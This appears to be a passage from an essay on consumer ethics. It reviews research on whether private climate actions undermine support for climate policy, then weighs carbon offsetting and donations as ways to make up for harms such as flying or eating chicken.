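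Later work suggests that this happens only under certain conditions. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, gave 3,182 Americans a similar checklist. It slightly reduced support for a carbon tax described as costing households about $60 a month, but not for one described as paid by industry. In a second experiment, 49.8% of people who saw no checklist supported the household version, compared with 45% of those who only ticked boxes, a difference that could be due to chance. Support was 57% among those who also wrote about how their actions reflected their values and identity.

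Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, found no loss of support in experiments with about 1,200 people in Iran and Australia. Participants rated lists of individual or government measures, which is a weaker test than getting people to change what they do.

Anthropocene's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause?* (2026) reports on a more relevant study, which surveyed almost 2,800 Australians every year from 2021 to 2024. People who took more private climate action also protested more and supported more climate policies. But when someone's private efforts increased from one year to the next, their activism and policy support were no more likely to rise or fall the year after. The same values most likely explain all three.

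Private action doesn't seem to do lasting political damage, but it doesn't seem to turn people into activists either. Raimi (2022) concludes that losses of political support are often small and can be avoided. Goldwert and colleagues found that even learning the correct ranking of 21 private actions slightly reduced people's willingness to vote, march and take other collective action. It fell by 2.1 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.9 in the control group. Their lesson didn't cover what collective action achieves, and they recommend including this in future lessons.

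### Paying to undo the harm

People can also keep buying a product and pay to make up for the harm. Budolfson, in *Consumer Ethics, Food Ethics, and Beyond*, describes a coffee shop whose managers force the staff to work on Thanksgiving for the lowest legal wage. A customer can't change that, but can leave a tip large enough to make the workers better off than if the customer had stayed away. A customer can't compensate a chicken that has already been killed for food. At best, as Budolfson notes, the money can help other animals.

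The case for offsetting is strongest when the payment prevents the harm instead of compensating for it. If a traveler pays to remove 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air soon after a long flight, the climate ends up about where it would have been without the flight, so the expected harm is close to zero. At €100 a tonne, the price charged by the supermarket in Rodemeier's study, offsetting the flight costs €200. If the trip is worth more to the traveler than the ticket price plus €200, flying and offsetting leaves the traveler better off than staying at home, without leaving anyone else worse off in expectation.

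That assumes the offset works. Trees take decades to absorb the carbon, they can burn, and someone might have planted them anyway. If only half of the promised tonnes are real, the traveler has to buy twice as many, for €400. Cheap offsets would also run out if everyone relied on them, because land for trees is limited.

Compensating for a harm is harder to defend than preventing it. A person who poisons one neighbor and pays for another's life-saving operation has not made up for the poisoning. Similarly, when someone eats chicken and donates to improve the lives of laying hens, the additional chickens still suffer and the donation helps different birds. An act consequentialist can accept this exchange if the overall outcome is better, but people who think animals have rights usually can't.

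Even for a consequentialist, a donation justifies eating chicken at the 44 ordinary dinners only if our shopper would otherwise give less. The shopper loses $208 of enjoyment by giving up chicken for a year and spares 39 birds, or one for every $5.33. If a charity can spare a bird for less than that, donating $208 does more good than a year without chicken. But the shopper could donate the money and also skip the ordinary dinners, each of which does $7.50 of harm for $2 of enjoyment.
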